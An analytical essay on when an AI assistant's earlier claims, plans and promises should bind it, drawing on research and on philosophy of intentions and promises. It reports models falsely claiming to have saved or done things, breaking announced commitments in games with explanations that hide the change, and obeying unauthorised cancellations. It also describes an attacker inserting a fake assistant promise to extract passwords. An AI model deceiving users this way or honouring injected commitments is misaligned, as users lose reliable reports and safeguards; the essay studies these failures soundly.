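The difference between the two Qwen models does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger one also ran at lower numerical precision on a different server. But letting smaller models reason before replying had a similar effect. With reasoning, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in 9% of runs, down from 53%. It also became more likely to obey people with no standing to release it, with the rate rising from 11% to 46% after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway.

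A bystander could also revive a cancelled promise. In runs without a policy, when the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word 67–100% of the time, and gpt-6.1-sol did so 8% of the time. Most of them acted immediately instead of waiting for the condition the creditor had set.

### Letting the model keep the record

In the next experiments, Wei and colleagues gave the models parts of the record. A note after each message stated what the assistant had promised and to whom. This made the models less likely to obey the wrong person, but Gemma carried out 74% of the promises that the creditor had cancelled, up from 53% without the note. The note still listed those promises as open, so a record that omits releases can be worse than no record. When the researchers added a line recording the release, the rate fell to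 32%.

The researchers then let five of the models keep a ledger themselves. They wrote the entry for the original promise, and the model could add promises or mark them as open, released, done or on hold. They showed it the ledger after every message. Its instructions required it to record every change but did not specify who could release a promise. In another version, they added a one-paragraph policy that only the requester or someone she named could cancel a promise, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with her.

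| Model | Released promises carried out, before and with the ledger | Messages without standing logged as releases, ledger alone and with policy | Strict accuracy, policy alone and with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% → 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% → 40% |
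| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% → 83% |

The ledger almost eliminated the error of carrying out released promises in four of the five models, although Qwen3.8-27B had rarely made that error without it. Llama recorded most releases correctly but often did not act on what it had written. Strict accuracy counts an episode as correct only if the model did the right thing and, where necessary, told the creditor. It improved clearly for gpt-6-luna. The other four models had smaller gains that may be due to chance, since their uncertainty ranges overlap.

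Without the policy, the ledger made the models worse at ignoring people without standing. Gemma logged 84% of these people's messages as releases. It wrongly dropped promises in 55% of runs, up from 11% without the ledger, again after subtracting the runs in which it would have dropped them anyway. A wrong entry, like an unlucky first answer about Python, determines what the model does afterward. If a colleague tells the engineer's assistant not to bother with the report, and the assistant writes "released" in its ledger, it will read that entry after every later message and never send the report.

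A written record can therefore make up for a poor memory, but it can still be inaccurate. Before recording a message, the assistant has to decide what the message does, which requires a rule about who has standing. With the policy, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6-luna avoided nearly all false releases, but Llama still logged 68% of the messages as releases. In a real workplace, the assistant would also have to notice its own promises, since nobody would write the first entry for it.

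### A reason to keep the promise

Even an accurate ledger does not give the assistant a reason to do what the ledger records. A model may give little weight to its announcement when it has another goal. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games. The prompt contained the model's own public announcement of what it would do and the other players' announcements, and the model then made its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

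The announcements resemble publicly stated plans more than promises, and there can be good reason to reconsider a plan. The researchers chose the announcements, much as Wei and colleagues inserted promises, and told the models to maximize their own payout. Nobody had accepted a promise from the models or been given the power to release them from one. It would therefore be rash to conclude that these models break more than half of their promises.

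In one game, three players fish in a lake and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps to this, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and everyone keeps their catch. This counts as a lie in the study, but the other players would have little reason to object, since they each get four fish instead of none.

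Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, but only 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. So the models seem to have given some weight to the others' interests, or at least to have found it harder to work out how to exploit them.

A useful comparison is a model that ignores its own announcement and chooses only by the rules and what the others have announced. The researchers tried every possible announcement equally often. Such a model would depart from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. Its average over the six games would be

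(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3 ≈ 67%

GPT-5-mini matched these figures in every game. The nine models' average of 56.6% is only ten points lower, which suggests that the announcements had little influence on most of their choices. But Qwen3-30B departed from its announcements in 29.4% of scenarios, and never did so in a game about contributing to a common fund.

Most models' explanations usually did not mention breaking a promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, classified the explanations for 20,428 departures from announced choices. It found no acknowledgement of the change in 54% of them and only neutral wording, such as "reconsidering", in another 30%. The remaining 16% openly described breaking the model's word or reasoned strategically about doing so. If the announcements had no effect on the models' choices, it is unsurprising that the explanations rarely mentioned them. The explanations may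 also omit some of what influenced those choices.

Models do not always keep to announcements they wrote themselves. In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play the same games for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. When all five players were copies of the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the private plan, so most were not simply the result of a change of plan after hearing from the other players.

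Even this did not always mean a model was exploiting anyone. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama usually announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Claude broke its announcement every time in the first round of that game, but only 6% of the time in the second, after it had seen the results.

In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as *cheap talk*, meaning nonbinding statements that cost nothing to make. The resulting differences in earnings lasted all ten rounds. A shared record would not have settled the disagreement, because the players could agree on what each had announced and still disagree about whether it was binding.

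The engineer's assistant has no payout to maximize, and nothing in her request gives it a reason to withhold the report. In the workplace episodes, where the models had no competing goal either, five of the six kept a promise that hadn't been cancelled more often than not. The difficulty arises when the assistant also has instructions to save computing time or finish another task first. The ledger can show that the report is due, but the assistant has to rely on its training or instructions to decide how much priority to give it.

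### Promises that should not have been made

A record also can't show whether the assistant should have made the promise. Singh has long debated this with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thinks a commitment should exist only once the creditor accepts it, since otherwise someone could "commit" to harming her. Singh replies that the creditor can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it.

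Neither proposal protects third parties. Suppose the engineer asks her assistant to forward a colleague's private messages to her once he goes on holiday, and it agrees. She has accepted the promise, and the record lists a debtor, a creditor and a condition. Her colleague cannot release the assistant from the promise and may not know about it. The company's rules could cancel it, but only if someone has decided that assistants should not do such things.

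Other promises are harmless but impossible to keep. Under Searle's ability condition, such a promise is defective, whereas Singh holds that an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to all 120 passengers. On either view, the engineer needs to know whether the promise can be kept before she relies on it. An airline has to wait to see who turns up, but whether an assistant can keep a promise is often clear at once, because that depends on its tools and on whether it will run again.

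Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They used five setups: one without tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they made a promise they had no means of keeping, and in 8.7% they reported something as done when it wasn't.

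The exact rate is uncertain. More than half of the requests came from templates written for the study, and models failed less often on requests from real collections, for instance in 26.2% of replies to commands originally given to voice assistants. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human readers considered acceptable, but the overall rate was still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, although it was also the judge. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

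Models did not always use the right tool when they had it. With a scheduler available, the open models failed in 14.8% of replies. They made 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler without calling it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. With a memory available, the model claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved something it had not. This is a problem for any ledger that a model keeps itself, since the model may tell the user "I've noted that" without adding an entry.

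Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. Telling the models when they would run and what they could do reduced failures to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Explicit instructions to use the right tool or admit that they couldn't help reduced failures without tools by about 41 percentage points, but with a scheduler, refusals of reminders that the models could have set rose by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite faulty ones reduced failures without tools by 42.5 points and added only 0.8 points of unnecessary refusals with a scheduler.

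Rewriting the reply makes it honest but does not set the reminder. If the engineer's assistant has a tool that can restart it when the tests finish, it should use that tool when it makes the promise. Otherwise it could say, "Write to me when the tests pass, and I'll send you the report." It can keep that promise because her message will start it running again.

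## When an earlier output should bind

By the end of the week, the engineer's assistant has written her several hundred sentences. Here are five possible rules for which of them she can hold it to:

1. Every output binds. The assistant must keep repeating, and acting on, whatever it has written.
2. No output binds. On each turn the assistant does what now seems best, and its earlier words create no duties.
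3. An output binds only if it survives resampling, which means that the model mostly gives the same answer when someone asks again from the same context.
4. An output binds by default, until the assistant can state a reason that defeats it.
5. The force of an output depends on its kind. The assistant must defend or withdraw a claim, keep a plan until there is reason to reopen it, and perform a promise unless the creditor releases it.

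The strict rule, under which everything binds, and the resampling rule were constructed for comparison. The strict rule exaggerates Hamblin's account, which allows speakers to retract commitments, and the resampling rule is adapted from majority voting.

The view that nothing binds resembles one published by Donald Davidson. He compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what a person now knows, and saw no general reason to act on it if the report turns out to be wrong. The default rule comes from Bratman's reply, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), that people leave their plans alone by default. Both wrote about intentions, so applying their views to claims and promises goes beyond what they said. The rule that distinguishes kinds combines published accounts of claims, plans and promises, but the combination is also this report's own.

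The table applies the rules to six cases. In the last one, the engineer has fixed a bug that harmed nobody and asks whether she should tell her client. The assistant says she should, an answer it would give on 60% of draws.

| Case | Everything binds | Nothing binds | Binds if it survives resampling | Binds by default | Depends on the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table name | Can never change | Can change at any moment | Usually lapses | Stays until there is reason to change it | Stays until there is reason to change it |
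| Python claim | The assistant repeats it even if it is false | No duty to correct it | Usually lapses, with no duty to correct it | Stands until someone has evidence against it | The assistant gives grounds or withdraws it |
| Promised report | Due even if she cancels it | Sent only if that still seems best | Depends on how often the model would have offered it | Lapses if there is a good reason not to send it | Due unless she releases the assistant |
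| Inserted statement | Binds if the model takes it for its own | No force | Depends on how likely the model was to write it | Stands until the assistant learns who wrote it | The assistant corrects it if someone may rely on it |
| Contradictory regenerated replies | The assistant must stand by both | It need not stand by either | At most one survives, and often neither | Each is a reason to reopen the other | It answers for what she read, and cannot defend both |
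| Moral judgement | The same verdict for ever | A fresh verdict each time | Usually lapses | Stands until someone has an argument against it | The assistant gives reasons or withdraws it |

### Keeping an arbitrary choice

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser explain how someone can reasonably take one option without any reason to prefer it. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* summarizes the distinction by saying that people choose when their preferences decide between the options and pick when they are indifferent. In *Opting* (1984/85), Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones. A guest who waited for a reason to take a particular sweet would go without. She adds that picking isn't always trivial, because it is defined by evenly balanced reasons, however much is at stake.

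In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The assistant can justify picking some name, because the table needs one, but it can't justify picking "orders" over "purchases". Once other code refers to "orders", however, the assistant has a good reason to keep that name.

Suppose ten parts of the program refer to the table, and the model samples the name independently for each, with a 60% chance of "orders" and a 40% chance of "purchases". All ten names would match only about 0.6% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of "orders" each time, about one program in ten would contain a mismatch, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 90%.

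On Hedden's view, the existing code is reason enough to keep using "orders". That works if the assistant writes the parts one after another. But suppose ten copies of the model write them at the same time, sharing only the sentence "I'll call the table orders". They have no existing code to match. Each copy has a reason to use "orders" only if it expects the other nine to use it, and it can expect that only if they treat the announcement as settling the table's name.

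Reopening a plan also takes work. Bratman points out that a plan soon becomes entangled with other plans, so reconsidering it means working out what else would have to change. He therefore distinguishes cases in which changing the plan would be worth the trouble of reconsidering it from cases in which it would not. Suppose "purchases" is slightly clearer than "orders" and would save the engineer's team ten minutes over the life of the project. If each reference takes a minute to change, renaming is worthwhile with five references but not with forty. An assistant may be able to change forty references in seconds, but it can't so easily change a colleague's spreadsheet or his habit of looking for "orders".

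New information does not always justify reopening a plan. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. He has to reconsider if he learns that he can't get to the theatre, but normally not if he learns of another reason to see the play. The answer is less clear if he learns that the tickets cost more than he expected or that a string quartet is also playing. People mostly respond to such news by habit, because stopping each time to decide whether to reconsider would use up the time that planning is supposed to save. Good habits also make a person easier to plan with. Bratman would go further out of his way to have lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such arrangements.

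Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, applies this to software. A program's test for whether to reopen a plan has to take less computation than deliberating again, since otherwise the program could deliberate from scratch every time. He proposes that a program should reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is valuable enough in some respect that the program can assess with almost no computation. If the engineer mentions that all her company's other databases use "purchases", that name has the obvious advantage of matching them, so the assistant should reconsider.

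Bratman suggests that the designers of an artificial planner could make it stick to its plans more firmly than he would recommend to a person. A person who clearly sees that she would do better to drop a plan has no good reason to keep it merely because keeping plans is usually wise. But a designer can build in whatever policy works best in the long run, even if the program sometimes keeps a plan it should have dropped. This suggestion fits language models less well than the planners of 1992, because language models can consider arguments about their own rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will understand the reasons for its rules and ideally agree with them. Such an assistant has much the same difficulty as Bratman's reflective person if a rule requires it to keep a plainly bad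 plan.

### Why a claim is different

The name "orders" works because the assistant keeps using it, but sticking to the answer about Python doesn't make the library run on 3.9. When the assistant makes a claim, it commits itself to either defending the claim or withdrawing it. If it reads the release notes and writes, "I was wrong, the library needs Python 3.10," it has honoured that commitment, which it would have broken by keeping quiet.

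An unlucky sample affects later answers when the assistant builds on it without checking it, or becomes more confident in it because it appears in the conversation. Holding the assistant answerable for its claims requires neither, so it need not amplify sampling noise.

For claims, the default rule puts the burden of argument on the wrong person. If the engineer asks "Are you sure?" without offering evidence, an assistant following the rule could reply that nothing has changed since it answered. But her question alone entitles her to hear the assistant's grounds for the claim. With a plan, it is fair to expect the challenger to give a reason, because the only answer to "Why orders?" may be that the table needed a name. With a promise, even a good reason may not be enough, since only the engineer can release the assistant from sending the report.

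The stated reason may also be false. In some of Wei and colleagues' workplace episodes, a coworker said that the promised action was impossible, for instance because the meeting room was closed that day. Four of the six models used the available tool to check this in at most 35% of runs, and the model that checked most often did so in 65%. If any stated reason were enough to cancel a promise, people with no power to release the assistant from it could cancel it by making up a reason.

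### People who have already relied on it

By the time the assistant reads the release notes, the engineer may have told two colleagues that the old server is good enough, and one of them may have cancelled the order for a replacement. If the assistant just uses the right version from then on, they will keep relying on the wrong one. It should say which earlier statement was wrong, what the correct version is, and which of its files depend on the mistake, such as the installation script and the user manual. It probably can't contact her colleagues, but it can point out that anyone she told needs the correction.

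How thoroughly a model should correct an earlier answer depends on what people have done with it, and hardly at all on how likely the answer was. An engineer who has cancelled a server because of a wrong answer needs to hear about the mistake, whether the model would have made it in 40% of samples or 99%.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) distinguishes duties based on reliance from duties based on a promise. In Scanlon's view, someone who deliberately or carelessly leads another person to expect something of him must take reasonable steps to keep her from suffering a significant loss because of that expectation. A timely warning may be enough. If he gave her an assurance that he knew she wanted, he normally has to do what he said unless she agrees otherwise.

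The table name could create either duty. Suppose a colleague saw the announcement and wrote a program that reads from "orders", although nobody promised him that the name would stay. The assistant should warn him before changing the name, and perhaps keep the old one working for a while, but it does not need his permission. It would need his permission if it had agreed to use "orders" for the sake of his program.

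### What resampling can decide

The resampling rule is attractive because it seems harsh to hold a model to an answer that it would usually not give. To apply the rule, somebody has to decide how many fresh answers must agree. Suppose that the developer's software asks the model five more times, from the context in which it first answered, and that the output binds if at least four of the five agree with it. An answer with probability p then survives with probability

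5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The chance that an answer binds is 99.9% if the model gives it on 99% of draws, 92% if on 90%, 34% if on 60%, and 9% if on 40%. Near the middle, whether an answer binds is again largely a matter of luck. Two engineers could receive the same 60% answer, and only one might be able to hold the assistant to it.

Generating five fresh answers also takes roughly five times as much computation as the original, which is little for a yes-or-no question but a lot if the assistant has to check forty packages each time. The test is a poor way to decide whether to reconsider by Cariani's requirement, because even one fresh answer means working through the whole question again. The assistant can't avoid this by asking itself five times in the same conversation, because the drift that Kim and colleagues found would keep the answers from being independent checks.

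A wrong answer passes the test if the model gives it consistently. If the model learned from an outdated table and gives the same wrong answer in 99% of samples, the rule makes that answer binding almost every time.

Unstable errors fail the resampling rule, which can be worse for the person who received one. Suppose the library does support Python 3.9, but an engineer got the wrong answer, which appears in 40% of samples, and bought a new server. Under the rule, that answer probably never bound the assistant, so it owes her no correction, though she needs one most. Disagreement among fresh answers is a good reason to check a claim or withdraw it openly, but not to act as if nobody had made it.

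Arbitrary choices also often fail the test. If two table names are equally good and the model draws each half the time, the name already in use passes only about 19% of the time. The rule would therefore unsettle decisions where consistency matters more than which option was chosen.

The rule fails altogether for promises. Suppose the assistant would have offered to send the report on only three draws out of ten. Under the rule, its promise would bind only about 3% of the time, even though the engineer has gone home expecting the report. She never saw the other draws, and she, not the developer's software, has the power to release the assistant from its promise. Similarly, a builder who accepts a job has to do it even if he would have turned it down on most other mornings.

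Resampling before the assistant replies, when nobody has yet relied on its answer, avoids this problem. If the model rarely offers the report, or gives conflicting answers about Python, the software can hold back the draft and have the model check its facts or express doubt.

### Regenerated replies

Many chat programs let users regenerate a reply. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations of a conversation as a tree, and point out that a suitable interface would let a user go back and explore several branches. Suppose the library supports Python 3.9 according to the first reply, but needs 3.10 according to the regenerated one.

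If the engineer read only one of the outputs, the assistant is answerable to her for that one. A claim commits a speaker because the speaker puts it forward to somebody, so an unsent letter does not commit its writer. The same applies when a service generates two replies and displays only one.

The reply she read may not be in the model's context. She might act on the first reply before a colleague who shares the account regenerates it. If the conversation continues from the new reply, the context contains only the replacement, but the assistant still owes her a correction if the first reply was wrong. If she quotes a sentence from the first reply, the assistant should not deny writing it. It could say that the sentence isn't in the current conversation, that an earlier version may have contained it, and that she should not rely on it until one of them has checked it.

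If she read both replies, the assistant has made two claims that can't both be true, and it has to withdraw at least one. Regenerating the first reply doesn't withdraw it, since she may only have wanted to see whether the answer would change. Regenerating could matter more when the reply contained a promise. If she regenerates a reply that offered the report and continues from one that doesn't mention it, she may have turned the offer down, or she may only have wanted a shorter answer and still expect the report. The assistant can't tell which from the new branch alone.

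Regenerating a reply also doesn't undo what the assistant did while producing it. If the assistant created a table called "orders" while producing the first version, that table may still be in the database when the second version gives the table's name as "purchases".

### Words that someone else inserted

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that developers can send the model "assistant" messages that the assistant did not generate. Suppose a developer's program begins every conversation with a prewritten greeting in the assistant's turn, and the greeting says that the library supports Python 3.9. The engineer can't tell that the model didn't write it. If the assistant discovers that the claim is false, it should correct the claim but doesn't have to defend it, much like the programmer who said "3.9" by a slip of the tongue. Any defence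 has to come from the developer. If the claim appeared only in a hidden example that no user saw, the assistant owes nobody a correction.

An inserted promise is a harder case. On Singh's account, the assistant would owe nothing for a promise that somebody else placed in its turn. But an engineer who reads "I'll send you the report" will still rely on it, so the assistant should either send the report or tell her in good time that it won't. She may also have a complaint against whoever inserted the promise.

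A rule that bound the model to everything in its turn would be dangerous, because anyone who could write there could commit it to anything. An attacker might insert a sentence in which the model agrees to hand over customers' passwords, then ask it to keep its word. Models often fail to recognize such insertions, so the model can't rely on doing so. Under OpenAI's rules it doesn't have to, because OpenAI ranks instructions by their authority, gives the model's own messages none, and tells the model not to let them influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. An earlier "yes" therefore can't make a forbidden request acceptable, whether the model or an attacker wrote that "yes".

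### A divided moral judgement

A 60–40 split in a model's answers does not show that the advice to tell the client about the bug was a pick. Ullmann-Margalit allows that people can pick in weighty matters, but picking requires evenly balanced reasons. The answers may have been split because the model did not account for something decisive, such as a contract clause that requires reporting all bugs.

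In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that reasons sometimes seem to run out because two options are *on a par*, meaning neither is better and yet they are not equally good. She rejects the explanations that people merely lack information or that there is no common unit for measuring the options. A small improvement helps to tell parity from equality. Any slight extra reason to tell the client would settle the matter if telling him and keeping quiet were exactly equal, but it might not if they were on a par.

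A missing fact, an exact tie and parity could all produce the same split, so resampling alone can't show which one is responsible. In any of these cases, the assistant has presented its advice as correct, so it must either give the engineer its reasons or withdraw the advice. "I had to say something" would be an acceptable explanation for its choice of table name, but not for its advice about her duty to a client. The assistant would do better to tell her that the case is close and set out the considerations on each side, since the decision is hers.

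The assistant has more reason to keep its first verdict when it judges many similar cases. Suppose a company lets it decide whether to accept late expense claims, and ten employees have the same excuse. If it sampled a new verdict for each employee, it would accept about six claims and refuse four, and it could give those four employees no reason for the difference. If it follows its first ruling, it treats all ten alike, although there is a 40% chance that it refuses them all. Fairness gives it a reason to keep the ruling as a plan. But the ruling also rests on a claim about what the employees deserve, so if one of them shows that the claim is mistaken, the assistant should correct the ruling for all ten.

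### What developers ask of their models

Published specifications of model behaviour address several of these duties. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction, which would rule out promising a report the assistant can't send. It also lists expressing uncertainty as a way to limit harm from mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

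Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from a source of the same rank. If the engineer asks for a report and then writes "never mind", the assistant should drop it, as it should whenever someone releases it from a promise made to them. However, such rankings do not fit promises well, because rank alone does not give anyone the power to release the assistant from a promise. If a developer forbids the report after the assistant has promised it, the assistant may have to obey, but it should tell the engineer that the report isn't coming.

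OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT cuts material from conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts remain. A promise could disappear from the context this way even though no one released the assistant from it.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think rules make more sense in some cases, including when mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical and when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Promises often fit both descriptions, because the person who receives one has to plan around it and other people may try to talk the assistant out of it. The constitution also lists standards of good professional work that Claude should use as a starting point, including doing what one says one will do and being honest about one's mistakes.

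OpenAI says that its specification is partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The engineer can test the assistant herself by giving it a release note that contradicts its answer about Python, asking it to update the installation script, and checking whether it mentions that its earlier answer was wrong.
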